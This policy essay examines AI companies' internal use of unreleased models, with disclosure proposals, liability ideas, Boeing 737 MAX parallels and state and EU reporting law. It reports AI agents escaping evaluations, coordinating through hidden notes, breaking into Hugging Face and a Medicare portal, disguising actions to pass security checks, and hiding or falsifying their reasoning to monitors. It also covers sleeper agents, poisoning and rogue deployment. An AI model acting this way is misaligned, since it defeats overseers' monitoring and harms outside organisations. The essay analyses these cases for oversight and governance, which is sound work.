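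Sharing the danger doesn't make people within the companies agree either. Mint's *Anthropic, OpenAI employees raise AI safety concerns*, which relays reporting by Axios in November 2026, describes researchers and executives divided over whether development of the most advanced models should continue at all. They would all suffer the same catastrophe, so their disagreement must come from something else, such as different estimates of the risk or different stakes in going ahead.

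### Warnings from people who could not stop the tests

Months before OpenAI's agents attacked outsiders, two employees warned top executives by e-mail that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests, the New York Times reported in September 2026. The executives answered that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. The employees said that OpenAI added no security measures in response, and that colleagues had raised similar concerns for months, which the company either brushed aside or acted on too slowly. The Straits Times (*OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security*, 2026) and DT Next also carried the story.

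OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told the newspaper that the company was committed to safety and took any security concern seriously. He said it had internal channels for reporting safety issues and acted immediately on flaws that outside security researchers found. He also said OpenAI recognised "a need to move faster", had slowed some of its AI development and was strengthening security in research and testing.

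The employees spoke anonymously, and the newspaper disclosed in the article that it is suing OpenAI over copyright. But the reporters had seen messages between the employees and the executives, and OpenAI confirmed in its account of the July incident that it had not extended its automated monitors to the evaluations in which the agents escaped. This evidence makes the substance of the warning credible, though it doesn't establish that the measures the employees wanted would have stopped the agents.

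The OpenAI employees understood at least part of the danger but had to persuade executives who wanted to keep to a release date, whereas the Gulfstream pilots could have stopped a test but had misunderstood the danger. A test pilot can put the burden of proof on the maker just by refusing to fly, but if an engineer refuses to run an evaluation, the company can assign a colleague to do it.

The power to stop the evaluation would not have been enough by itself. Axios reports that a security tool alerted OpenAI on 27 June, two weeks before the break-in, and that the staff on call traced the activity to agents that were using their improvised message board to move through the network. The staff decided that the evaluation didn't need to stop. Like the pilot's rule, OpenAI's later policy of pausing by default after the most serious alerts puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue,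 but it only covers dangers that the monitors detect.

Legislators could also put the burden of proof on either side. *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies* describes a draft federal bill, which Wiblin attributes to Anthropic, that would let the government halt a model's training only if it proved to a court that there was an imminent risk of catastrophe. The order would expire after 45 days unless the government proved its case again. Wiblin is campaigning for tougher scrutiny of AI companies, and a government order is a much bigger intervention than a pause inside one company. Still, anyone who had to meet that standard would need to know far more about the danger than a pilot who feels uneasy on the runway.

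An employee of an AI company probably shouldn't have a veto as open-ended as a pilot's, since she isn't being asked to risk her life. The company could instead let certain named staff pause a test for a few days without fully justifying it. It would have to protect them from losing pay or shares for using this power, or they would soon stop using it.

### Liability, deferred pay and reliance on the system

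If AI staff don't naturally bear much of the risk, a law or contract could make them bear more, most obviously through liability for damage. Fortune's *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months* (2026) suggests that liability for rogue agents would probably fall on the company that created them. This would give the company's owners a reason to want better safeguards, and it would cover harm to strangers, which an engineer's personal risk mostly doesn't.

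Liability works badly for the largest harms, because a company can't pay more than it has. Suppose a company with $100 billion runs a 1 per cent risk of causing $1 trillion of damage. It imposes an expected loss of $10 billion on other people but can expect to pay only $1 billion. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has proposed that courts award punitive damages after smaller accidents that could easily have been catastrophes, so that the company pays for the larger risk before a catastrophe bankrupts it. Courts would have to estimate how close an accident came to being much worse, which is difficult even for specialists.

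Liability also tends to fall on shareholders, while the executive who hurried the tests may have moved on or have insurance. Deferred pay puts the executive's own money at risk. After the financial crisis, British regulators made banks hold back part of their senior managers' bonuses for up to seven years and cancel it if misconduct or serious failures of risk management came to light. An AI company could do the same with executives' shares, which would suit harms that take years to appear, such as a flaw that one model passes on to the next. But executives who lose money whenever an incident becomes known have a reason to keep incidents quiet. It would be better to cancel the shares of those who ignored or hid a warning than of everyone who was in charge when something went wrong.

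Companies can also show concern about safety by delaying their own work. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that Anthropic postponed training its next model by at least six weeks, to January 2027, to work on security and alignment, and that OpenAI said its September pause put it at a competitive disadvantage. A delay is more convincing than a statement of concern because a reckless company would be less willing to delay. But outsiders can't tell how much either company lost, or whether Anthropic would have been ready to start training in November.

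The remaining substitute is closest to the original idea of developers going first. A developer could rely on its model for its own security or management before selling it for such work. Executives would then share some of their customers' risk and quickly feel the effects of a failure. But the stakes have to be large enough to matter. In 2025 Anthropic let a Claude model run a small shop in its office, and the model lost money by selling metal cubes for less than they had cost. The experiment was useful, but Anthropic's willingness to lose a few hundred dollars gave customers no reason to feel safer.

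Having the model guard the company's network would be a much more serious commitment, but it is the wrong place to start. The model would need the kind of credentials that OpenAI's agents stole in July, and if it misused them or let an attacker in, the harm could include stolen weights that nobody can recover. The company would be putting outsiders at risk to prove its confidence. It would be safer for executives to let the model handle their own budgets, contracts and travel, with backups and a spending limit. If it made a mistake, the people who approve the release would lose some money and be embarrassed, but they could undo most of the damage.

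## What developers should disclose about internal use

Outsiders learn little from an executive's reliance on an unreleased model unless they also learn what went wrong while she used it. Boeing's pilots and engineers worked with the 737 MAX for years before any airline flew it, and they noticed problems that later played a part in two crashes. Regulators and airlines heard about most of these problems only after people had died.

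### What Boeing knew about the 737 MAX

The MAX's engines were larger and further forward than those of earlier 737s, which changed how the aircraft handled when its nose was high. To compensate, Boeing added software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal part of the tail. Boeing first designed MCAS for unusual high-speed manoeuvres. In 2016 the company extended it to low speeds and let it move the tail by up to 2.5 degrees at a time instead of 0.6. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time. On both fatal flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, a wrong reading from that sensor made MCAS push the nose down repeatedly until the crew lost control.

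In 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly in a simulator, and judged the result "catastrophic". Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would respond in about four seconds. In September 2020, the transport committee of the US House of Representatives published findings that criticised Boeing for keeping the test result from the FAA and its customers.

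In November 2016 the MAX's chief technical pilot discovered in a simulator that MCAS now worked at low speeds. He had told the FAA otherwise, and he wrote to a colleague that he had "unknowingly" lied to regulators. Apparently Boeing's engineers had not told him about the change. The FAA group that decided what training pilots needed did not learn of it before the first crash. The group's report left out MCAS, as did the airlines' manuals and training. In a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived this group. A jury acquitted the chief technical pilot of fraud the following year.

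In August 2017, Boeing's engineers also found that a cockpit alert meant to warn pilots when the aircraft's two sensors disagreed didn't work on most MAXs. The company decided that safety didn't depend on the alert, planned to fix it in 2020 and kept delivering aircraft. It told the FAA and the airlines only after the first crash, more than a year later.

An international panel of aviation authorities reported in October 2019 that the FAA had not fully understood MCAS, partly because Boeing's information about it was spread across many documents. The House committee blamed both Boeing's lack of transparency and "grossly insufficient oversight" by the FAA.

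Boeing already had much of the information, but the people who could have demanded a second sensor or trained pilots for the failure did not, so more test flying would not have solved this problem. By the time the head of the FAA flew the repaired aircraft in 2020, his agency knew how the software worked.

### What silence tells an outsider

Internal use can reassure outsiders only if they can count on the developer to disclose serious failures. Suppose outsiders initially think there is a 30 per cent chance that a model caused a serious failure during six weeks of internal use, and the developer announces nothing. If they expect the developer to disclose 90 per cent of such failures, they should lower their estimate to about 4 per cent. If they expect it to disclose only 20 per cent, they should lower their estimate only to about 26 per cent.

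A developer that reports no failures in internal use needs to say how many tasks its staff ran, because a clean record over a hundredth as many tasks is consistent with a failure rate a hundred times higher. Outsiders also need to know which version the staff used, what permissions the system had, and what share of failures the staff and monitors would have caught.

### Two proposals for what to report

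Charnock and colleagues presented a list of proposed disclosures at a 2026 workshop of ICML, a machine-learning conference. It has four categories:

| Category | What the developer would disclose | Main benefit | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | How internal models differ from those on sale, their scores on tests of AI research skill, and their share of the company's internal computing | Outsiders can see how fast internal progress is | Rivals learn the company's strategy and may speed up |
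| Usage | The kinds of task, how long models work without human direction, and how many changes to the training process a human expert reviews | Outsiders can judge how much damage a failure could do | Rivals learn working methods, and the company may attract criticism |
| Safety mitigations | The safeguards, the company's attempts to defeat them, and results on tests of misalignment | Experts can find weaknesses | Attackers or a misaligned model can use the details to evade the safeguards |
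| Governance | Forbidden uses, who has access, how staff report concerns, and how the company responds to bad behaviour | Outsiders can see whether anyone is responsible when trouble starts | The company may examine itself less closely, or excuse itself by pointing to a rival that does less |

Charnock and colleagues propose dealing with most of the risks by publishing summaries and giving the details to regulators and trusted outside experts. They cite David Rein, a METR employee who spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal agents and found several new weaknesses. This is good evidence that outsiders can improve a company's safeguards, but Rein was able to test the system, and someone who had only read a description of it might have found none of the weaknesses.

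For companies that won't disclose everything, Charnock and colleagues suggest starting with four items: which worrying behaviours the company monitors and how it would respond, where its internal models are much more capable than its public ones, what safeguards it has, and what share of changes to its training process a human expert reviews. Companies would report every 90 days, or sooner if their use of internal models changed significantly.

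None of those four items describes what has gone wrong, though Charnock and colleagues do say that disclosing recent incidents would help outsiders. They also considered asking how many internal deployments were active, how long each had lasted and how long the tasks were, but gave these figures lower priority. That may be right for tracking progress in AI research, but anyone judging whether weeks of internal use should count in a model's favour needs these figures first.

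Delaney and colleagues wrote their guide to writing internal-use risk reports for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. In such a report, a developer describes the risks of using its own models inside the company and the safeguards it has in place. They want each report to make a safety case covering two threats: a model that does harm on its own initiative, and an employee who misuses, alters or steals a model. For each threat, the developer presents evidence about means, motive and opportunity.

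For a coding agent, evidence about means would include how much of the company's real engineering work it can do and whether it can hide its actions. Evidence about motive would include how it behaves in staged situations where it seems to be unwatched, and any worrying conduct in real use. Delaney and colleagues want a low threshold for reporting such conduct, so that readers see warning signs as well as confirmed misalignment. Evidence about opportunity would include the agent's permissions, how much of its code goes live without human review, what fraction of known bad actions the monitors catch, and how often they raise false alarms. The monitors' catch rate is especially useful because it helps readers estimate how many failures could have gone unnoticed when the record looks clean.

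They expect that as models become more capable, arguments that a model lacks the means to do harm will weaken first. Arguments that it lacks the opportunity need regular testing by people trying to defeat the controls. They think motive will matter most in the long run, although it is hard to measure because a model can pretend to be aligned.

A developer must report on any model that poses more risk than anything it has released, whether because the model is more capable, has fewer safeguards or was trained in a way that makes misalignment harder to rule out. If a new model or an unexpected incident undermines the existing safety case, the developer has 14 days to submit a new one. Otherwise it reports quarterly, briefly if little has changed. The developer must give the strongest arguments against its own conclusion and, if it leaves out a type of evidence, explain why, since readers can't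 otherwise tell whether a missing test was irrelevant or the company skipped it.

Fourteen days is a third of the time between the first staff use of Claude Mythos Preview and its announcement, so a regulator could receive the report well after the riskiest change. The guide also excludes failures in which the model isn't pursuing a harmful goal, such as writing faulty code because a task is too hard for it. That exclusion is reasonable in a guide to sabotage and theft, but such failures are much of what developers are supposed to discover by using their systems before release. Finally, the safety case has to show only that internal use adds little risk beyond that of publicly available systems, so a company could meet this standard more easily after a rival released a dangerous system.

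Neither proposal guarantees that a report is true. Charnock and colleagues concede that a developer could understate its risks if nobody can check, but they think it has little incentive to mislead because its statements leave a written record. But Boeing's employees also left a written record, and prosecutors used it only after 346 people had died.

### Who needs to know what

The public needs enough information to judge a company's claims. Before a general release, that would include roughly how many tasks staff gave the model, which versions they used, how many serious failures they found and what the company changed as a result. These facts reveal little to an attacker. The public does not need the exact rules that trigger a monitor's alarm.

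Regulators need more detail, including about models that the company may never release. Delaney and colleagues would put material on insider threats in a separate confidential annex, because a dishonest employee could use a description of the company's staff vetting and access controls to get around them. They also suggest that a company consider whether a misbehaving AI system could read what the company publishes.

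Auditors need access to the model, the logs and the staff to check whether a report is accurate. METR has begun this kind of work. Charnock and colleagues describe a risk assessment for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models. It was the first assessment to compare companies in this way.

Organisations that an agent has harmed need to know quickly what it accessed or changed, which passwords to change and whom to call. They can start repairs without knowing why the model acted as it did. Both proposals focus on informing the public, regulators and outside experts, although victims need information most urgently.

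### The law in December 2026

No federal law in the United States requires AI companies to report dangerous incidents, as Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI "Kill Switch"* (2026) pointed out in September. The main rules come from three states and the European Union:

| Law | When it applies | What it requires for internal use | What it leaves to the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
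| California's SB 53 | Since January 2026 | A published safety framework, confidential risk summaries, and incident reports within 15 days | What the summaries contain, and what counts as using a model "extensively" |
| New York's RAISE Act | From 1 January 2027 | Nearly the same, with registration and incident reports within 72 hours | Nearly the same, unless the state adds rules |
| Illinois' SB 315 | Audits from January 2028 | An outside audit of whether the company follows its own safety plan | How good the plan is |
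| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | General-purpose models since August 2025 | A safety framework and serious-incident reports, with detailed model reports once a model is on the market | Its own risk levels, which changes are "material", and whether to sign the Code |

SB 53 requires a developer to publish a transparency report only when it deploys a model, which the law defines as making the model available to a third party. A large developer must also publish a framework describing how it manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model evades oversight. It must send summaries of its assessments of that risk to California's Office of Emergency Services every three months, or on another "reasonable schedule" that it chooses.

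These assessments were originally going to be public. According to a California Legislature analysis, amendments made them confidential, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections. Transformer reports that companies had fiercely opposed publication and that a single science adviser now reviews the summaries. Thomas Woodside, co-founder of the Secure AI Project, told the outlet that the law sets no minimum standard for safety practices and that outsiders can't know what companies file.

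Incident reports are also confidential, but the state may share them with the legislature, the governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). The governor and legislature also receive an anonymised annual summary, according to *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*.

New York's law adds registration, so the state will know which companies to question. But as Kwon and Casper point out, registration won't reveal which models those companies run internally. New York's Department of Financial Services can issue regulations, which might set a minimum for what the reports must contain. Unlike California's law, New York's has no whistleblower protections, which matter because an employee may be the only person who can tell the state that a report is incomplete.

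The EU AI Act doesn't mention internal deployment by name, so whether it applies depends on its definitions. The Act applies when a company puts an AI system "into service", which includes supplying it for the company's "own use" in the Union. Kwon and Casper argue that this covers a developer that gives its European staff a model for real work. The Act's duties for general-purpose models refer only to placing a model on the market. However, under one of the Act's explanatory, non-binding recitals, a model counts as on the market once its provider has built it into a system and put that system into service.

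The same recital also gives developers an argument against coverage. It says the duties should not apply when a company uses its own model for purely internal processes that aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. But it adds that models with systemic risk, the category that covers frontier models, should always be subject to the relevant duties. Frontier models therefore seem to be covered, so far as a recital can settle the matter.

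A developer might also rely on the Act's research exemptions. One covers systems that a company develops and puts into service for the "sole purpose" of scientific research and development. Another covers research, testing and development before a system reaches the market or enters service. A company could argue that using a model to help train its successor is research. Kwon and Casper reply that speeding up the development of commercial models is product development. Their reading looks stronger, especially when the same agent also maintains the code that serves paying customers, but nobody has yet tested the limits of these exemptions. A developer could also avoid the question for a time by giving a new model only to staff outside the EU.

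Even if the Act covers internal use, European regulators may learn little about a model that never reaches the market. The Code of Practice ties detailed model reports to market release. Before then, regulators mainly receive a general description of the company's safety process. Once a model is on the market, companies that have signed the Code must also describe how they have used the model, including to develop or oversee other models.

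### Whether the incidents of 2026 were reportable

California told journalists that the attack on Hugging Face did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Mackenzie Arnold, a legal researcher quoted in Transformer, thought the attack did not seem to qualify under the New York or Illinois laws either.

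The threshold is high because SB 53 focuses on catastrophes. According to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026), the law counts a risk as catastrophic if it involves at least 50 deaths, losses above $1 billion, or a chemical or biological weapon. A developer must report harm from such a risk even if the harm is purely financial. If the risk is not catastrophic, a developer that loses control of a model must report the incident only if someone dies or is injured, so a model could break into a hundred companies without its developer having to report it.

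SB 53 also requires developers to report some model deception even if it causes no harm. The model must have deceived its developer to evade controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. The cases that come closest to this definition are OpenAI's long-running model, which disguised an action to get past a security check, and Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic's monitors found had made rare attempts to cover up violations. But the developer makes the first judgement about whether the risk has materially increased, and because reports are confidential, outsiders can't tell whether either company filed one.

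The attack on Hugging Face is more likely to be reportable in Europe, where the Code of Practice requires reports of serious cybersecurity breaches throughout a model's life. GPT-5.6 Sol, which took part in the attack, was already on sale, but the research model that did most of the damage was not. Whether the Code covers the research model depends on the dispute over developers' own use of their models.

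California may lower its threshold. In September Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend how the law could cover loss-of-control incidents. The recommendations he presented on 18 November include wider incident reporting and independent checks during training, development and deployment, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). Licensed verification organisations would give regulators their unredacted findings. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* notes that the recommendations have no legal force unless the legislature acts. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out SB 53, also concludes that California needs to ensure the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

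### How long disclosure took

Someone waiting to hear about a failure faces two delays. The developer has to discover the failure, and then it has to tell someone.

| Event | From event to discovery | From discovery to disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty sensor alert on the 737 MAX | About three months after the first delivery | More than a year |
| Public posting by OpenAI's long-running model | Short, since OpenAI closed the post quickly | About ten weeks or more |
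| OpenAI agent's access to a Medicare portal | 44 to 74 days | 10 to 40 days |
| OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face | 9 days | 1 day |
| Anthropic's three incidents | Three to four months for the earliest | About a week, for the victims it could reach |

The Medicare case shows both delays. On 18 June 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model got into a data portal of Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system, and read non-public statistics. OpenAI says the model was looking for answers during an evaluation and saw no personal health records. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026), the company learned of this in August, while reviewing its records after the Hugging Face attack. It told the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after the event, by e-mailing a publicly listed address.

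OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney on 6 October. He said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first, but had since learned that it is "better to inform even with partial information" (Information Age, *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*). He also agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach without OpenAI's e-mail. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes e-mails and texts that show Canberra was also slow to respond to the message.

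A developer can reasonably wait for more facts before reporting an incident publicly, but that is a poor reason to delay telling the victim. The portal's operator had its own logs and could have helped establish the facts. It also needed to find out whether other intruders had used the same weakness.

Neither New York's 72-hour reporting limit nor California's 15-day limit applied in this case. If they had, OpenAI could not have met New York's, and would have met California's only if it had learned of the breach on or after 26 August. Both limits concern reports to a state government, so the victim might still have waited just as long. Reporting deadlines start when a developer discovers an incident, so shortening the six to ten weeks before OpenAI noticed the breach would require better monitoring.

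OpenAI told the inquiry that it had informed more than 100 organisations worldwide about security incidents involving misaligned agents. The company was spending over $500,000 a day to search about 50 petabytes of data for old incidents. The public has detailed accounts of only a handful of these incidents. Some of the others may be trivial, but outsiders can't judge this without at least a count by severity.

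### Security, trade secrets and candour

Developers have good reasons to keep some information private. A full description of a monitor would help anyone trying to evade it, and a rival could infer from exact figures for computing power that a new model is coming. But a company can report that its monitor catches 80 per cent of staged attacks without explaining which ones it misses, and it can give computing figures as ranges. These concerns justify redacting parts of a report, but they hardly apply to telling a victim that its systems were attacked.

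In *Catastrophic Liability*, Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) argue that documentation can also benefit the company, because a developer that can prove it took care faces less risk in court. They think aviation's strict rules for documenting software have helped innovation by making liability more predictable. The MAX is a difficult case for this view, because those rules existed while Boeing was developing MCAS and the important facts still didn't reach the people who needed them.

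The harder objection is that a company that must publish whatever it finds may look less closely, and its staff may stop putting their worries in writing. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge this risk. Kierans and colleagues cite research which found that Japan's nuclear industry, before the Fukushima disaster of 2011, formally complied with rules while practising "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge. If disclosure rules made AI companies behave like this, the public would learn less from a larger number of reports.

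Aviation has dealt with a similar problem since the 1970s. In December 1974, a TWA airliner descended too early while approaching Dulles airport near Washington and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same kind of clearance and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but there was no system for passing the warning on to TWA.

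The FAA set up a reporting programme the next year, but pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could take away their licences. In 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish them, took it over. A pilot, mechanic or air traffic controller who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can normally avoid a penalty. NASA removes the names, warns the industry about urgent hazards and puts many of the reports in a database that anyone can search. The protection doesn't cover crimes, accidents or deliberate violations, and manufacturers must still report serious failures to the FAA.

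An AI version of aviation's near-miss reporting system could let engineers at any developer report to a body that cannot fine the company or tell their managers. The body would share a description of the failure, with names removed, so that other developers could look for the same problem. Anthropic found its own three cases only because OpenAI had disclosed one, which suggests that such warnings would be useful. California also keeps incident reports confidential, but it publishes so little from them that other companies can't learn much. Because there are far fewer frontier developers than airlines, readers could often guess which company a report came from, so the body might have to delay or combine some reports.

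Candid reports help only if someone has the power to act on them. In November 2018, after the first crash of a Boeing 737 MAX, a US airline captain used NASA's aviation safety reporting system to complain that the aircraft's manual was "inadequate and almost criminally insufficient". The MAX kept flying until after the second crash, four months later.

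## Whether holding systems inside the company adds to the risk

Better disclosure would show outsiders more of what happens while a company uses a model only internally, but some critics object to the internal use itself. They argue that a model can do its worst damage before anyone outside the company has used it, so a rule requiring long internal use may do more harm than good.

### Dangers that come before release

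Most industries test a product before selling it because the product mainly endangers its buyers. METR's January 2025 essay *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* argues that this approach suits AI badly, because a company can endanger the public simply by possessing a powerful model or using it internally. METR was worried about theft of the model, misuse by the company's staff, and models that act on goals nobody intended.

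In April 2025 Stix and colleagues, writing for the safety organisation Apollo Research, added two more dangers. A company might lose control of a model without noticing, or it might gain so much power from the model that democratic institutions could no longer check it. Each of the five arguments needs a premise about what a model can do and another about when it can do it:

| Danger | What the model makes possible | Why it can happen before release |
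|---|---|---|
| Theft | Anyone with the weights can run the model and remove its safeguards | The weights exist as soon as training ends |
| Misuse by staff | A few people can do serious harm with a powerful model | Staff get access first, often with fewer safeguards |
| Harmful autonomous action | A model can pursue goals that nobody gave it | It can act during training or internal work |
| Undetected loss of control | A model that hides its aims can gain resources and shape its successors | Companies use new models for AI research straight away |
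| Concentration of power | A company whose AI speeds up its own research can leave everyone else behind | Outsiders can't respond to a lead they can't see |

The risk of theft comes more from having a model than from using it. METR points out that a company can end the risks of internal use by stopping that use, but a thief can still take the weights. Selling access doesn't remove the risk of theft, since the weights stay on the company's servers. A long delay before release does make theft more valuable, however. AI Frontiers notes that a foreign state that wants to reach the frontier has to steal a model while it is still internal, because a released one is already months old. The remedy, which METR recommends, is to secure the weights before training a more powerful model.

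Early release wouldn't prevent misuse by staff, who would still have access. Limiting who can use the model and having someone read the logs would do more to prevent it.

The argument about autonomous action has gained the most evidence since 2025, including the case of OpenAI agents writing to Hugging Face's site during training. METR assessed four developers' internal models, and its main finding, given in *Progress Report* (2026), was that the companies' own agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs on its own without people knowing. This is a judgement about what the agents could have done, and it covers only starting such a group, which is much easier than keeping it going once people look for it.

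Neither organisation wanted companies to stop using their own models. METR says testing before release is probably necessary, though not enough, and asks companies to at least test for dangerous abilities before wide internal use. Stix and colleagues want companies to test a model for scheming (covertly pursuing goals that the developer doesn't share) before staff get to use it. They also want rules on who may use it and for what, two internal bodies to oversee its use, reports to selected government agencies, and joint plans for emergencies. Anthropic's 24-hour review and OpenAI's three-stage procedure include some of these measures.

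### Why AI research is the highest-stakes use

Both Apollo arguments depend on companies using their models to do AI research. A model that does this work may write the code for a safety test, generate training data, grade another model's answers or summarise an experiment. If it does any of these badly, the company ends up with a false belief about its next model, or the next model inherits a flaw, and there is no server outage or customer complaint to reveal the mistake.

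Suppose that 10 per cent of new models have a dangerous flaw, and that a company's safety tests catch 90 per cent of those and never raise a false alarm. A model that passes then has about a 1.1 per cent chance of being flawed. Now suppose that a fault in the AI system running the tests halves the catch rate to 45 per cent. A model that passes now has a 5.8 per cent chance of being flawed, but the company sees the same pass. It would be equally misled whether the cause was scheming or an ordinary bug.

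A small number of bad training examples may be enough to corrupt a successor model. AI Frontiers cites a 2023 experiment in which researchers manipulated a model's output by slipping as few as 100 poisoned examples into its training data. Such a fault could also survive testing. In 2024 other researchers built "sleeper agents", models that pass safety tests but misbehave under a specific trigger. People planted the fault on purpose in both cases, so the experiments don't show that a model would do this to its successor unprompted.

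In this use, the developer may not notice failures at all, and the harm falls on whoever uses the later models. That undermines the argument for going first, which assumes that the developer will notice failures sooner than outsiders and bear the harm itself. A clean record from six weeks of AI research is therefore much weaker evidence than one from six weeks of maintaining servers, where somebody would have noticed an outage. A company can get some of that evidence back by having people, or an unrelated model, repeat a sample of the safety tests from scratch.

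### How much of the research AI does

In September 2026 Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). The word suggests more independence than the company claimed. *Claude Rated "Lead" for 26% of Anthropic R&D Work; None Fully Autonomous* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Anthropic rated none of the work as fully autonomous.

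The best outside check is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A small METR team spent 11 weeks reviewing Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. The main result, reported in the Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, is that scores on Anthropic's index of AI benchmarks have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power didn't explain the change. It tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI assistance, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026).

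The figure is less certain than the interval suggests. Lorica notes that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 if the analysis includes other companies' models. Much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers, whereas much of research is deciding which question to ask.

Employees reported a much larger effect. In informal polls and interviews, those who used the most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. Both figures could be right, since a researcher who writes code 12 times as fast may still wait just as long for an experiment to finish. But people are poor judges of their own productivity, and the employees' estimate is open to the same doubts that METR (2026) raised in May about a staff survey Anthropic had relied on in an earlier risk report. METR criticised the survey's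 sample size and framing, and noted the difficulty of getting calibrated answers to such questions.

Readers can't check most of METR's reasoning, because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this made checking harder. In a statement reported by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said the details were commercially sensitive and could give others "a roadmap" for going faster. That fear is reasonable, but the redactions leave the public relying on a summary.

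Even by the lowest estimates, AI research is a serious use of internal models, but the estimates don't show that AI has taken over the research. Human researchers remain in control at Anthropic, and according to McCandlish, METR found that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own.

### The argument for releasing sooner

If the greatest danger comes from a model's work inside the company, delaying its release may protect people at the wrong point. *Beware delaying public deployment* makes this argument. It is a post from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, written about four months after Anthropic's staff began using Claude Mythos Preview. Its reasoning runs roughly as follows:

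1. A company uses each model to help build a more capable one.
2. Once a model does the research by itself, its goals largely determine its successor's goals.
3. If those goals are bad, a check before the successor's release will probably fail. The successor may fake good behaviour, outmanoeuvre its opponents or escape, and competition will push the company to release it anyway.
4. The time to intervene is therefore before the earlier model starts doing the research.
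5. Delaying public release while internal work goes on doesn't intervene at that point, and it widens the gap between what the company has and what everyone else has.

In the fictional scenario *AI 2027*, a model called Agent-4 automates AI research in late 2027 and builds a misaligned successor. By December the company and the government are deferring to that successor, so a safety check in 2030 would be pointless.

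The post lists several drawbacks of a wide gap. Society has less time to understand each new ability and respond to it. Power stays with the few people who have access. Outside safety researchers have only older models to study, and the public can't use the newest ones to reason better or to coordinate. The writer tentatively concludes that companies shouldn't delay public release unless they also slow development and internal use, but says this conclusion could easily change.

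METR's assessment of Anthropic gives some support to the point about understanding. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, from thezvi, cites the commentator Peter Wildeford's observation that the acceleration appears only when the data include unreleased models. Someone who looked only at public models could have argued that progress had jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old pace. But outsiders learned about the acceleration from a report, without access to the models. Disclosure can therefore close part of the gap in understanding, though it doesn't change who can use the most capable systems.

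Current evidence is not enough to support the second and third premises. They describe a model that does the research by itself and can defeat whatever its makers try, which is well beyond leading a quarter of the work under human control. METR saw no significant bottleneck to further acceleration, and if it is right, the argument may soon become sound. For now, the argument is a reason to watch how companies use models in research rather than to release every model early.

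The post also concedes that delay probably reduces misuse in the short term. It describes the effect over one to five years as unclear, and says that in the long run delay is likely to make misuse worse by leaving society unprepared for a sudden jump. Its writer also suspects that the biggest drawback of early release is that rivals would use the model to speed up their own AI research. Companies could try to block such use, as Anthropic has begun to do, but a rival can divide a research project into innocent-looking tasks.

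The writer would have released Claude Mythos Preview soon after training, judging the risk of global catastrophe from such models to be quite low. But many harms fall short of global catastrophe, and a few weeks' head start let maintainers patch flaws in software that millions of people use. In 2025, AI Frontiers had recommended using the internal period this way, calling it an "adaptation buffer". The writer replies that giving access to selected partners misses most of the benefits of public release. That seems right about public understanding, but not about software flaws, because a fairly small number of maintainers can fix them.

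Rules that apply only at release, such as California's requirement for a transparency report, can also widen the gap. Liability for damage can do the same, because it mostly affects products that people outside the company use. A company can put off both by keeping its model internal.

### The dispute of November 2026

Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Axios, 24 November) that many employees no longer believed their companies could safely release their newest models. The claims came from more than two dozen unnamed people, who said the models had become difficult, "if not impossible", to contain or control in internal tests. They said some of the most advanced models hid their reasoning or wrote a false account of it to satisfy the people monitoring them.

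Some sources thought the problems had a technical solution, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. There was also debate about reserving future frontier models for internal use and giving outsiders only products built on them, such as products for businesses or scientists. This would make internal deployment permanent, the outcome Apollo and AI Futures feared. Business Today, summarising the Axios report, adds that researchers also warned of risks from internal testing and use.

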